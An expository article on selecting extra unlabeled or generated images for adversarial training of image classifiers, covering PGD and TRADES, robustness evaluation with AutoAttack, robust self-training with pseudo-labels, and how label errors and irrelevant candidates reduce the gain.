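# Choosing extra unlabeled or generated data for adversarial training

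## Adversarial training and the task of choosing extra data

Adversarial training teaches a classifier to withstand small, deliberate changes to its inputs. Before each update, the training program alters the images within a fixed limit to raise the classifier's error, then trains the classifier on the altered images. This method needs far more data than ordinary training. Labels from people are expensive, so researchers take the extra images from large unlabeled collections or generative models, which supply millions of candidates. Many of these images show nothing the classifier is supposed to recognise, show it ambiguously, or are given the wrong label, so researchers have to choose which ones to keep.

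### The attack and the defence

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier misclassifies it. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a stop sign that a recognition system mistakes for a speed-limit sign.

Researchers fix in advance a limit on the size of the change, called the perturbation budget and written $\varepsilon$. For images they mostly use the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, and software stores each value as a level from 0 to 255. The usual budget of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change all 3,072 values by up to eight levels each. Some papers instead use the $\ell_2$ norm, the Euclidean length of the whole change, and accuracies under the two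 norms are not comparable.

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its label, $\mathcal{D}$ the distribution they come from, $\theta$ the classifier's parameters and $\delta$ the perturbation. $L$ is the loss, normally cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct class. The inner maximisation is the attack, and the outer minimisation is training. The formula is attractive because it covers every perturbation within the budget, so a classifier with a loss near zero here would resist even those nobody has tried.

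Finding the exact inner maximum is NP-hard, so training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). For one image it runs like this:

1. Pick a random starting perturbation inside the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixel values, which gives, for each value, the direction that raises the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step $\alpha$ in that direction, using only the sign of the gradient.
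4. Pull back any value that has left the budget or the valid pixel range, then return to step 2.

In symbols, with $\Pi$ for the pulling back:

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi\Big(\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta^{(k)},\, y)\Big)$$

*Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) and *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) both use ten attack steps with $\alpha$ = 2/255 on CIFAR-10. The allowed range for a pixel value is 16/255 wide, so ten steps can move the value from one end to the other. The classifier then takes a single training step on the perturbed images, and the attack starts over on the next batch.

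Each PGD step requires a forward and a backward pass through the network. Ten PGD steps plus the training step take roughly eleven times as much computation as ordinary training, and every extra image requires this computation each time it is used.

Ten steps of PGD are not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. To test how close PGD gets, Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times from random points around single images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were almost the same, with no outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that other gradient-based attacks would not find perturbations with much higher loss.

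Plain adversarial training fits only the perturbed images, and accuracy on untouched ones suffers. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts: images that the classifier gets wrong anyway, and images that it gets right but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of a decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has a term for each:

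$$L(f(x),\, y) \;+\; \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} D\big(f(x),\, f(x+\delta)\big)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second penalizes predictions that change under attack, where $f$ gives the class probabilities and $D$ measures how far apart two sets of them are, usually by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The weight $\beta$ controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness. On CIFAR-10 with a small network, raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 1 lowered accuracy on clean images by 4.3 points and raised accuracy under a PGD attack by 18 points. Raising it from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raised accuracy under attack by only 6.

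The label $y$ appears only in the first term. The penalty encourages stable predictions around an image regardless of its class, so TRADES is well suited to unlabeled images.

### Measuring robustness

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test images that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under a stated attack and perturbation budget. A classifier can have high clean accuracy and no robust accuracy. In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 classifier in the ordinary way with 500,000 extra images, and it reached 96.4% clean accuracy but 0% robust accuracy.

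An attack can find adversarial examples but can't prove that none exist, so measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. Weak attacks leave this bound far too high, and one cause is gradient masking. When a classifier puts nearly all its probability on one class, the gradient of the cross-entropy shrinks until the computer rounds it to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the classifier looks robust even if it isn't.

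The usual remedy is AutoAttack, from *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). It combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other using a loss that is insensitive to the scale of the classifier's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that flips the classifier's decision. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An image counts as correct only if the classifier still labels it correctly under all four attacks.

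Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 published deterministic models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded ten points for 13 of them, and one CIFAR-10 model fell from 66.9% to 26.9%. The model of Mądry and colleagues lost only three points, from 47.0% to 44.0%, so their conjecture about PGD held up fairly well for their own network. Data selections may differ by only a point or two, so a PGD figure alone is weak evidence for comparing them.

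The realistic maximum for robust accuracy is also below 100%. In a small test reported in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), people scored only about 90% on CIFAR-10 images perturbed by AutoAttack, because roughly a tenth of the images no longer fitted their original label. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) took 98 CIFAR-10 models for the 8/255 budget from the public leaderboard RobustBench. The best of them has 75.28% robust and 93.6% clean accuracy, compared with 99.5% clean accuracy for the best ordinary classifier.

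### The datasets, and a habit of adversarial training

Most of the evidence on extra data comes from three collections of small images. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images spread over 100 classes, so each class has 500 training images instead of 5,000. SVHN consists of digits cropped from street photographs of house numbers, with about 73,000 core training images and another 531,000 easier ones. The easier set is convenient for experiments because researchers can hide its labels, treat it as unlabeled data, and then measure how much the labels would have helped. Carmon and colleagues use a perturbation budget of 4/255 on SVHN where others use 8/255, and this difference alone makes their robust accuracies look higher.

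On all three datasets adversarial training has a habit that ordinary training mostly lacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test accuracy peaks partway through a run, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and then falls while the training loss goes on improving. They named this robust overfitting. Turned from error rates into accuracies, their results at a budget of 8/255 are:

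| Dataset | Robust accuracy at best epoch | At end of training |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 28.1% | 21.4% |

Early stopping, which keeps the parameters from the best epoch, is a remedy that takes little compute. Rice and colleagues found that plain adversarial training with early stopping matched the published TRADES result. Gowal and colleagues stopped both methods early and found that TRADES still did better by about a point (51.9% against 50.8%). Of the other remedies that Rice and colleagues tried, only extra unlabeled data improved noticeably on early stopping, and only at some epochs.

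Robust overfitting complicates any comparison of training sets. A selection of extra images that merely delays the decline in robust accuracy will score several points higher if the experimenter compares final epochs, but the advantage may vanish if they compare each run's best epoch. The experimenter has to choose that epoch on a separate validation set, as Gowal and colleagues did, because choosing it on the test set, as in the table above, slightly inflates every figure.

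### The selection task

Extra data can raise both clean and robust accuracy, whereas changing $\beta$ in TRADES raises one and lowers the other. Using one network and plain adversarial training, Gowal and colleagues raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 84.9% to 90.9% and robust accuracy from 50.8% to 58.4% by adding 500,000 images. Pools have since grown much larger, and Huang and colleagues train with up to 50 million generated images, a thousand for every real one.

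Unlabeled images need labels before a classifier can train on them. These are usually pseudo-labels, which a trained classifier assigns in place of a person. Carmon and colleagues train an ordinary classifier on the labeled set and use its predictions as labels for the extra images. They then adversarially train a second classifier on both sets together. The first classifier does not need to be robust because it only sees clean images.

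Some pseudo-labels will be wrong, and the harm they do depends on the loss. Plain adversarial training uses the label to compute both the attack and the update, so a wrong label corrupts the image's entire contribution. Under TRADES, a wrong label corrupts only the first term of the loss.

Ghosh, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Efficient Semi-Supervised Adversarial Training via Latent Clustering-Based Data Reduction*, state the choice of data as an optimisation problem. Let $S$ be the labeled set, $U$ the candidate pool and $A$ the part of the pool to keep. Training on $S$ and $A$ minimises

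$$\frac{\gamma}{|S|}\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x,y)\;+\;\frac{1-\gamma}{|A|}\sum_{x\in A}\ell_{\text{adv}}(\theta,x,\hat y(x))$$

where $\ell_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss under attack, $\hat y(x)$ the pseudo-label and $\gamma$ the share of the objective that goes to the labeled images. Write $\theta(S,A,\gamma)$ for the resulting classifier. The task is then

$$\max_{A\subseteq U}\;\mathrm{RobustAccuracy}_\varepsilon\big(\theta(S,A,\gamma)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |A|\le m$$

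for some limit $m$, with robust accuracy taken over the distribution of the labeled data. Nothing in the objective rewards a selection for resembling the pool.

Exhaustive search for the best set of extra images is infeasible. The number of ways to pick 50,000 images out of 500,000 has about 70,000 digits, and testing a single selection takes a full adversarial training run, about two hours on 32 specialised processor cores in the setup of Gowal and colleagues. Practical methods compute a selection score for each candidate and keep one end of the ranking. This is a simplification, because the value of an image depends on what else is in the set. Two near-copies can both score well although the second adds almost nothing.

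The formula limits the number of images but not the number of training steps, which is also part of any real training budget. Gowal and colleagues train for 19,500 steps on batches of 512 CIFAR-10 images and 512 extra ones, so each CIFAR-10 image is used about 200 times and each of the 500,000 extra images about 20 times. If only a tenth of the extra images are kept and everything else is unchanged, each of those is also used about 200 times. A smaller selection is therefore repeated more often, and an experiment that ignores this can mistake a good or bad effect of the training schedule for an effect of the score used to select the images.

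In practice the task breaks into six decisions, in this order:

1. The source: the pool can be an existing image corpus, such as the 80 Million Tiny Images collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came, or the output of a generative model.
2. The relevance filter: most images in a general corpus belong to none of the task's classes, and a first pass has to remove them.
3. The score: the main options are a trained classifier's confidence, meaning the probability it gives to its most likely class, and learning stability, which *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training* (2021) defines by how often the classifier gets an example right under attack over the course of training.
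4. The cut-off: the experimenter chooses how many candidates to keep and from which end of the ranking, and the second choice is the contentious one, because an uncertain image may be informative or may just be bad.
5. The weight: $\gamma$, or the mix of labeled and extra images in each batch, determines how strongly the selected images pull on the classifier.
6. The test: the selection has to beat a random draw of the same size from the same filtered pool, with equal training steps and under a strong attack such as AutoAttack.

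## Why images without human labels can raise robustness

Adversarial training fails mostly on images the network has not seen. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) trained a CIFAR-10 network that withstood attack on almost all of its training images but on only 47% of the test images, though it classified about 87% of clean test images correctly. They also trained networks on random subsets of three image datasets and found that reaching a given robust accuracy took far more images than reaching the same clean accuracy. On SVHN, clean accuracy levelled off while robust accuracy was still rising with more images.

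More training data should improve robustness. Theory and experiments both suggest that most of this improvement comes from the images and much less from their labels, provided that an ordinary classifier can already label most of the images correctly.

### A model in which robustness needs more data

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robustness can need more data in a problem much simpler than image recognition. It has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$, and each input is a list of $d$ numbers:

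$$x = y\mu + \sigma z,\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,I_d)$$

The positive class is centred at $\mu$, which the learner does not know, and the negative class is centred at $-\mu$. The Gaussian noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ in each coordinate. Carmon and colleagues set $\|\mu\|^2=d$, so a typical coordinate of $\mu$ has size 1. They also set $\sigma^2=\sqrt{n_0d}$, where $n_0$ is the number of labeled examples that is enough to train a passable ordinary classifier. The attacker may change each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon<1/2$.

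A linear classifier with weights $w$ predicts the sign of $w^\top x$. Its two error rates have exact formulas, in which $Q(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$:

$$\text{clean error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top w}{\sigma\|w\|}\right),\qquad \text{robust error}=Q\!\left(\frac{\mu^\top w-\varepsilon\|w\|_1}{\sigma\|w\|}\right)$$

The only difference is the term $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, which is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. The best attack shifts every coordinate by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight. Suppose the classifier has learned from few examples, so that most of each weight is noise. On an ordinary input, the contributions of these noisy weights have random signs and largely cancel. The attacker chooses the sign of each shift separately, so the effects of the shifts add up. A classifier can therefore be good on ordinary inputs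 while its weights are too noisy to resist an attack.

The simplest way to learn $w$ is to average the products $y_ix_i$ over the labeled examples. This gives $\mu$ plus noise, and the noise shrinks as the number of examples grows. Robustness requires about $R=\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ times as many examples. The table gives the precise results and one worked case with $d=10^{12}$, $n_0=100$ and $\varepsilon=0.25$, where $R$ = 6,250.

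| Learner | Labeled examples | Unlabeled examples | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | $n_0$ = 100 | none | clean error at most 1/3 |
| Any learner at all | up to $n_0R/(8\ln d)$ ≈ 2,800 | none | robust error at least about 1/2 |
| Averaging | $4n_0R$ = 2.5 million | none | robust error at most 0.1% |
| Self-training | $n_0$ = 100 | $288n_0R$ = 180 million | robust error at most 0.1% |

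An error of 1/2 is useless, since a classifier that gives every input the same label achieves it. The second row, from Schmidt and colleagues, applies to every learning method, linear or not, however much computing power it uses. Their proof constructs an attack from what can be known about $\mu$ after $n$ examples, which is a Gaussian distribution centred on an estimate. The attacker subtracts this estimate from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Given the training data, both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero, so no classifier can separate them. The attack is within the budget as long as no coordinate of the estimate exceeds $\varepsilon$. With few examples, none does, because the noise is large enough to keep the best estimate of each coordinate close to zero.

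In the worked case, each coordinate has a mean of about 1 and a noise standard deviation of about 3,162, so a single coordinate is nearly useless for classification. A classifier that used the true $\mu$ to combine all trillion coordinates would be right with a margin of 316 standard deviations, and at least 237 under attack. A robust classifier therefore exists, and the only difficulty is finding it from data. With 100 labeled examples, the averaging rule has a clean error of about 16%, but an attacker can flip its prediction on practically every input.

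### Why the added examples need no labels

Carmon and colleagues proved the last row of the table. Their method first averages the $n_0$ labeled examples to get a rough classifier. It then gives each unlabeled example $\tilde x_i$ the pseudo-label $\tilde y_i$ that this classifier predicts, and averages the products $\tilde y_i\tilde x_i$. The result is

$$\hat w=\rho\,\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i z_i,\qquad \rho = 1-2\times(\text{share of wrong pseudo-labels})$$

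where $\tilde n$ is the number of unlabeled examples and $z_i$ the noise in each.

In the first term, each wrong pseudo-label contributes $-\mu$ instead of $+\mu$, so if a third are wrong, the signal shrinks to a third of its size. It still points in the direction of $\mu$, and the length of $\hat w$ doesn't affect a linear classifier's predictions. The second term is noise, which averages out as $\tilde n$ grows. The pseudo-labels do depend on this noise, because each $z_i$ helped to determine its own $\tilde y_i$, but only through the part of the noise along the first classifier's weights, which is one direction out of $d$.

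If the signal shrinks to a fraction $\rho$ of its original size, keeping the same signal-to-noise ratio takes $1/\rho^2$ times as many examples. The proof uses the conservative bound $\rho \ge 1/6$, which multiplies the number of examples by 36, and the remaining estimates multiply it by another 2. These two factors raise the constant from 4 in the labeled version to 288 in the table.

These constants are loose. Evaluating the error formulas directly for the worked case gives about 460,000 labeled examples for the averaging rule, or 100 labeled and about 980,000 unlabeled ones for self-training. That is less than a hundredth of the 180 million in the theorem. The lower bound of 2,800 is probably loose too. The useful result is that self-training needs about twice as many inputs as the averaging rule but about 1/4,600 as many labels.

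In *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) independently proved a similar theorem. When the data is somewhat less noisy, their method needs only one labeled example, and the number of unlabeled examples it needs is within a constant factor of the number of labeled examples a fully labeled method would use.

This result may not fully carry over to photographs, because the model makes favourable assumptions. Every unlabeled example in it belongs to one of the two classes, and irrelevant examples would raise the number required. The errors in the pseudo-labels also have almost no pattern, which is rarely true of a real classifier's mistakes.

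The need for extra data depends on the kind of input. Schmidt and colleagues studied a second model in which every coordinate is either +1 or −1. A classifier can round each coordinate to the nearer of the two values, which undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, and then one example is enough for robust accuracy. Rounding also works on real images that are nearly black and white. A rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

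### Classification loss and smoothness loss

Uesato and colleagues also have an argument that does not depend on Gaussian data. It starts from nearly the same split of the error under attack as TRADES:

$$\Pr[\exists x': f(x')\neq y]\;\le\;\underbrace{\Pr[f(x)\neq y]}_{\text{classification loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\Pr[\exists x': f(x')\neq f(x)]}_{\text{smoothness loss}}$$

where $x'$ ranges over all images within the perturbation budget of the clean image $x$.

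As in TRADES, only the first term contains the true label $y$. Checking whether a prediction changes within 8/255 of a photograph doesn't require knowing what the photograph shows. The smoothness loss is also the larger of the two. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues has 87% clean accuracy and 46% accuracy under attack, so it misclassifies 13% of the test images without any perturbation and another 41% only under attack. Unlabeled images can therefore help with the larger part of the error, while the existing labels already keep the smaller part fairly low.

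The smoothness loss alone is not a sufficient training objective, because a classifier that gives every image the same answer has a smoothness loss of zero. Uesato and colleagues ran into a version of this. When they let training adjust both the prediction on the clean image and the prediction on the perturbed one, the network learned to spread its probability evenly over all classes on unlabeled images, and its test accuracy stayed close to chance. Something has to hold the clean prediction in place. They tried three ways of doing this, under the name unsupervised adversarial training (UAT):

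- UAT-OT, with "online targets", uses the network's own current prediction on the clean image as the target and blocks the update from changing it.
- UAT-FT, with "fixed targets", uses pseudo-labels from a separate, ordinary classifier and then runs plain adversarial training on them.
- UAT++ adds the two losses together.

Labels mattered on CIFAR-10, where UAT-OT did worse than UAT-FT and UAT++. With 4,000 labeled and 32,000 unlabeled images, UAT-OT gained 12.9 points of robust accuracy over the best method without unlabeled data, while UAT++ gained nearly 22. UAT-FT also did much better than UAT-OT, but the two were about equal on SVHN.

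Carmon and colleagues found the same on a larger scale. When they used 500,000 extra images only in the smoothness penalty, robust accuracy reached 56.5%, compared with 62.5% with pseudo-labels. They suggest that the pseudo-labels were accurate enough to train on directly, and that a robust network's own predictions are poor training targets because its clean accuracy is lower. The smoothness argument explains why labels can be imperfect, but good labels still help.

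### Robust self-training

The method of Carmon and colleagues, robust self-training, is the neural-network version of the two-stage procedure in the Gaussian model. On CIFAR-10 it goes as follows:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labeled images, without any attack. Theirs reached 96.0% clean accuracy.
2. Run it once over the 500,000 extra images, which a separate classifier had picked from 80 Million Tiny Images, and store the most likely class of each as its pseudo-label.
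3. Start a new network and fill every training batch with 128 labeled and 128 pseudo-labeled images. Since there are ten times as many extra images, each of them has a tenth of the weight of a labeled one.
4. For every image in the batch, use ten steps of PGD to look for the perturbation that changes the predicted class probabilities most.
5. Update the network on the TRADES loss with $\beta=6$, and repeat for 39,000 batches.

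The new network is trained on each labeled image about 100 times and each extra image about ten times. Training took 28 hours on four graphics processors. The pseudo-labels never change, so a mistake in step 2 stays in the training set.

Splitting the work between two networks helps because robust accuracy requires more data than clean accuracy. The first network only has to be accurate on clean images, and 50,000 labels are plenty for that. The second has to be robust, for which 50,000 images are too few, so it is trained on 550,000. UAT-FT does the same but uses plain adversarial training instead of TRADES.

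### Results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN

The table lists the main robust accuracies from 2019. The first two rows come from Carmon and colleagues, who used a PGD attack tuned against their own model. The other two come from Uesato and colleagues, who used a simpler attack with 20 gradient steps. The rows are not comparable.

| Labeled + extra images | Budget | Labeled images only | Extra images with pseudo-labels | Extra images with true labels |
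|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 + 500,000 | 8/255 | 55.4% (TRADES) | 62.5% | not available |
| SVHN, 73,000 + 531,000 | 4/255 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 + 32,000 | 8/255 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 1,000 + 60,000 | 0.01 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |

Clean accuracy rose as well, from 84.9% to 89.7% in the first row and from 94.7% to 97.1% in the second.

The absolute figures are now out of date, and some were too high even then because the attacks were too weak. The gain from the extra images has held up better. Gowal and colleagues later trained models using TRADES, with and without the same 500,000 images, and tested them against a much stronger combination of attacks. Robust accuracy was 59.5% with the extra images and 51.9% without them, a gain of 7.6 points compared with the original 7.1.

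Randomized smoothing also tests robustness, but without attacks, so gradient masking cannot explain the gains it shows. A classifier labels many noisy copies of an image, and a large enough majority for one label proves, up to a small chance of sampling error, that no perturbation below a certain size can change the result. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations of 2/255, Carmon and colleagues certified 63.8% of CIFAR-10 test images with the extra data and 58.6% without it. On SVHN, they certified 69.7% with the extra data, 65.0% without it, and 70.0% when the extra images had their true labels.

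Preventing robust overfitting doesn't fully explain the CIFAR-10 result. The extra images did prevent the late decline in robust accuracy that Carmon and colleagues saw without them, under both sets of training parameters they tried. But when the researchers stopped the labeled-only run at its best epoch, it still reached only 54.1%, more than eight points below the run with the extra images and the same network architecture.

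Augmenting the labeled images was no substitute for new ones either, although both methods tested work well in ordinary training. A run that used only labeled images overfitted and reached 47.5% robust accuracy. Adding Cutout, which blanks out a random patch of each training image, raised this to 51.2%. Using AutoAugment, a set of learned image transformations, instead gave 47.4%.

The SVHN comparison is the cleanest evidence that human labels matter little, because only the labels differ between its last two columns. Pseudo-labels added 10.7 points, compared with 11.1 for true labels. However, only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels were wrong, since the extra SVHN images are easier than the test images. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a robust classifier can do without human labels when a machine supplies nearly perfect ones, but it hardly tests the effect of bad labels.

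Removing labels is a harder test because it makes the first classifier worse. Carmon and colleagues kept the labels of only some CIFAR-10 images, moved the rest to the unlabeled set and repeated the whole procedure. With 8,000 labels, robust accuracy matched that of the labeled-only method with all 50,000, and with 2,000 it was about two points lower. These results slightly overstate how well the method works with few labels, because the classifier that selected the 500,000 extra images was trained with all the labels. Uesato and colleagues ran a version using only CIFAR-10 images, and robust accuracy fell from 54.1% with 4,000 labels to 51.9% with 2,000 and 47.7% with 1,000.

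### How accurate the pseudo-labels have to be

Uesato and colleagues directly tested the effect of wrong labels in two series of experiments. They used 20,000 CIFAR-10 images to train the ordinary classifier and another 20,000 for UAT-FT, of which 4,000 kept their true labels and 16,000 got pseudo-labels. In the first series, they replaced a chosen share of the labels with random wrong classes. In the second, they reduced the ordinary classifier's training set from 20,000 images to as few as 500, which raised its error rate from 7% to 48%.

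Wrong labels made little difference to robust accuracy when up to 20% of labels were wrong at random, or when up to 23% were wrong through the classifier's own mistakes. With half the labels wrong at random, robust accuracy was less than 10 points lower, and still 8.0 points above the best method that used no unlabeled data. With 48% wrong through the classifier's own mistakes, it was 6.3 points above that method. Ordinary training was much more sensitive, losing 0.78 points of clean accuracy for each additional percentage point of such mistakes.

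UAT-FT tolerates wrong pseudo-labels, which is surprising because plain adversarial training uses the pseudo-label for both the attack and the update. Uesato and colleagues attribute this to the smoothness loss. If an image of a cat is labelled "dog", training pushes the network to predict "dog" for every image within 8/255 of it. The class is wrong, but the network still learns to make the same prediction throughout that neighbourhood.

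The results at 50% show more than "little harm", though. If the loss was up to 10 points and the remaining gain was 8, wrong labels may have removed about half of the benefit of the unlabeled images. The method without unlabeled data was also easy to beat because it trained on only 4,000 images.

Zhang, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Where is the Bottleneck of Adversarial Learning with Unlabeled Data?*, concluded nearly the opposite, that the quality of the pseudo-labels decides whether the method succeeds. They also kept 4,000 CIFAR-10 labels and treated the other 46,000 images as unlabeled, then trained a small ten-layer network with many combinations of label accuracy and number of extra images, using both plain adversarial training and TRADES. More accurate labels raised both clean and robust accuracy, and bad labels did more damage when there were more of them.

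Zhang, Han and colleagues criticize robust self-training because its first classifier labels all the unlabeled images once and learns nothing from them. In their setting, it got only about 73% of the CIFAR-10 labels right. They replaced it with two networks trained side by side, with a penalty for disagreeing on unlabeled images, so that each could correct the other. With this penalty alone, the networks became practically identical after about 350 epochs and could no longer correct each other. The researchers therefore also trained each network on adversarial examples made against the other, which kept the networks different. Label accuracy rose to between 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10, and from about 82% to around 90% on SVHN. Adversarial training on the better labels gave clearly higher robust accuracy.

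Much of the conflict comes from the choice of comparison. Uesato and colleagues find that adding badly labeled images works better than adding no images, while Zhang, Han and colleagues find that the same images work better with better labels. Both results can be true, and the loss of up to 10 points in the random-label experiment is consistent with both.

The labelers' error rates also differ. Carmon and colleagues' first classifier had 4% error on the CIFAR-10 test set. On SVHN, 1.6% of their labels for the extra images were wrong, and perfect labels could have added only 0.4 points. Uesato's group found that robust accuracy was nearly flat across a range of labeling error rates, but a labeler with 27% errors is just outside that range.

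Some disagreement remains, because on Uesato's curve an improvement from 27% errors to 15% should not matter very much. The *Bottleneck* experiments used a larger ratio of unlabeled to labeled images, up to 11.5 to 1 against 4 to 1, which may explain it. The smoothness term in their TRADES runs may also contribute, because they gave it a weight of 1 where Carmon and colleagues used 6, and a lower weight makes the labels more important. The weight can't be the whole explanation, since the effect also appeared under plain adversarial training. Both groups used fairly weak attacks in these experiments, and nobody appears to have repeated both sets of experiments under the same conditions.

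The kind of error probably matters as well as the number. In *NoiLIn*, which has the same first author as the *Bottleneck* paper, Zhang and Xu (2021) deliberately added random wrong labels to the training set. They drew new ones every epoch and increased their share once robust overfitting began, which reduced the overfitting and improved on the best existing methods. A network cannot memorise errors that change every epoch, but a weak classifier repeats its mistakes, and these often follow a pattern. If it always labels one type of cat as a dog, for example, a second network can learn this pattern as if it were true.

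Later methods try to correct the labels during training. *Revisiting Semi-supervised Adversarial Robustness via Noise-aware Online Robust Distillation* (2024) presents a method that starts with a better labeler, corrects for its likely errors, and keeps updating it alongside the robust network. Compensating for wrong labels does not always help, though. Gowal and colleagues tried label smoothing, which moves some of the target probability from the pseudo-label to the other classes and should soften the effect of mistakes, but it brought no improvement in any setting they tried with the 500,000 extra images for CIFAR-10.

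How much effort to spend on making pseudo-labels accurate depends mainly on how many human labels are available. With all 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels, an ordinary classifier mislabels about 4% of images like those in the dataset, so a selection method that only removed these errors could gain very little. With 4,000 labels, a quarter of the pseudo-labels may be wrong, and improving the labeler or dropping the images it is likely to mislabel is probably better than adding more images.

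## How distance from the training distribution changes the gain

In the Gaussian model, every unlabeled example came from the same distribution as the labeled ones. Real candidate pools are further from the training distribution and can differ from it in three ways. Some images belong to none of the task's classes, like a photograph of a teapot in a pool for CIFAR-10. Others belong to a class but look different from the training images of that class. Even if every image is suitable, the pool can still have the wrong class proportions, such as ten times as many dogs as frogs.

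Extra images moderately far from the training distribution still help, but less than closer ones, and images that are too far away add nothing or do harm.

### Candidates outside every class

The classifier that assigns pseudo-labels has no option for "none of these", so it gives the teapot one of the ten labels anyway. Carmon and colleagues worked out the cost in the Gaussian model. A fraction $\alpha$ of the $\tilde n$ unlabeled examples comes from the two classes as before, and the rest is pure noise centred at zero. The self-trained weights become

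$$\hat w=\alpha\rho\,\mu+\frac{\sigma}{\tilde n}\sum_{i=1}^{\tilde n}\tilde y_i z_i$$

where $\rho$ now depends only on the pseudo-labels of the relevant examples. An irrelevant example adds as much noise as any other but no signal. The signal therefore shrinks by the factor $\alpha$ and, as with wrong pseudo-labels, making up for this takes $1/\alpha^2$ times as many examples. With $R=\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ as before, their Theorem 3 has an upper and a lower half:

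$$\tilde n\ge\frac{288\,n_0R}{\alpha^2}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{robust error}\le 0.1\%,\qquad \tilde n\le\frac{c\,n_0R}{\alpha^2}\;\Rightarrow\;\text{robust error}\gtrsim\tfrac12$$

for some constant $c$. The lower half holds for at least one choice of $\mu$, and only for this self-training method. It shows that the factor $1/\alpha^2$ is a real cost of the method and not slack in the proof.

When half the pool is relevant ($\alpha=0.5$), it has to be four times as large as a clean pool, so it contains twice as many relevant examples. Doubling the pool would be enough if the irrelevant examples only took up space. By the same formula, a pool of $\tilde n$ examples is worth $\alpha^2\tilde n$ clean ones.

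| Relevant share $\alpha$ | Pool needed, relative to a clean pool | Relevant examples in it, relative to a clean pool | Clean equivalent of 500,000 mixed examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 500,000 |
| 80% | 1.6 | 1.25 | 320,000 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 125,000 |
| 20% | 25 | 5 | 20,000 |

By this arithmetic, an irrelevant example reduces the signal half as much as a mislabeled relevant one, because it contributes nothing instead of $-\mu$. The arithmetic also shows when to stop adding candidates ranked by how likely they are to be relevant. Another candidate raises $\alpha^2\tilde n$ only if its chance of being relevant is more than half the relevant share of the images already taken. Beyond that point a larger selection is worse, which may be why Uesato and colleagues lost accuracy when they went from 200,000 to 500,000 web images.

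The model makes the favourable assumption that the noise in irrelevant data points in no particular direction. The conclusions carry over to irrelevant data centred elsewhere only if that centre is nearly perpendicular to $\mu$. Thousands of tractor images with the pseudo-label "truck" would not meet this condition.

Carmon and colleagues tested this effect on CIFAR-10 by mixing their selected images with random ones in different proportions. They drew 500,000 random images from 80 Million Tiny Images, few of which show any of the ten classes. Every mixture had 500,000 images, so only the share of selected images varied. They trained a smaller network than in their main experiment, and without extra data it reached 52.1% robust accuracy under their PGD attack.

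Robust accuracy rose almost steadily with the share of relevant images. When none were relevant, the extra images gave a negligible gain but did no harm. At 50% the gain was noticeable, and at 80% it was close to the full amount. These results fit the table fairly well. In a separate experiment with the larger network, 100,000 of the selected images gave about half the gain of all 500,000. A pool equivalent to 320,000 clean images should therefore give nearly the full gain, and one equivalent to 125,000 should give roughly half.

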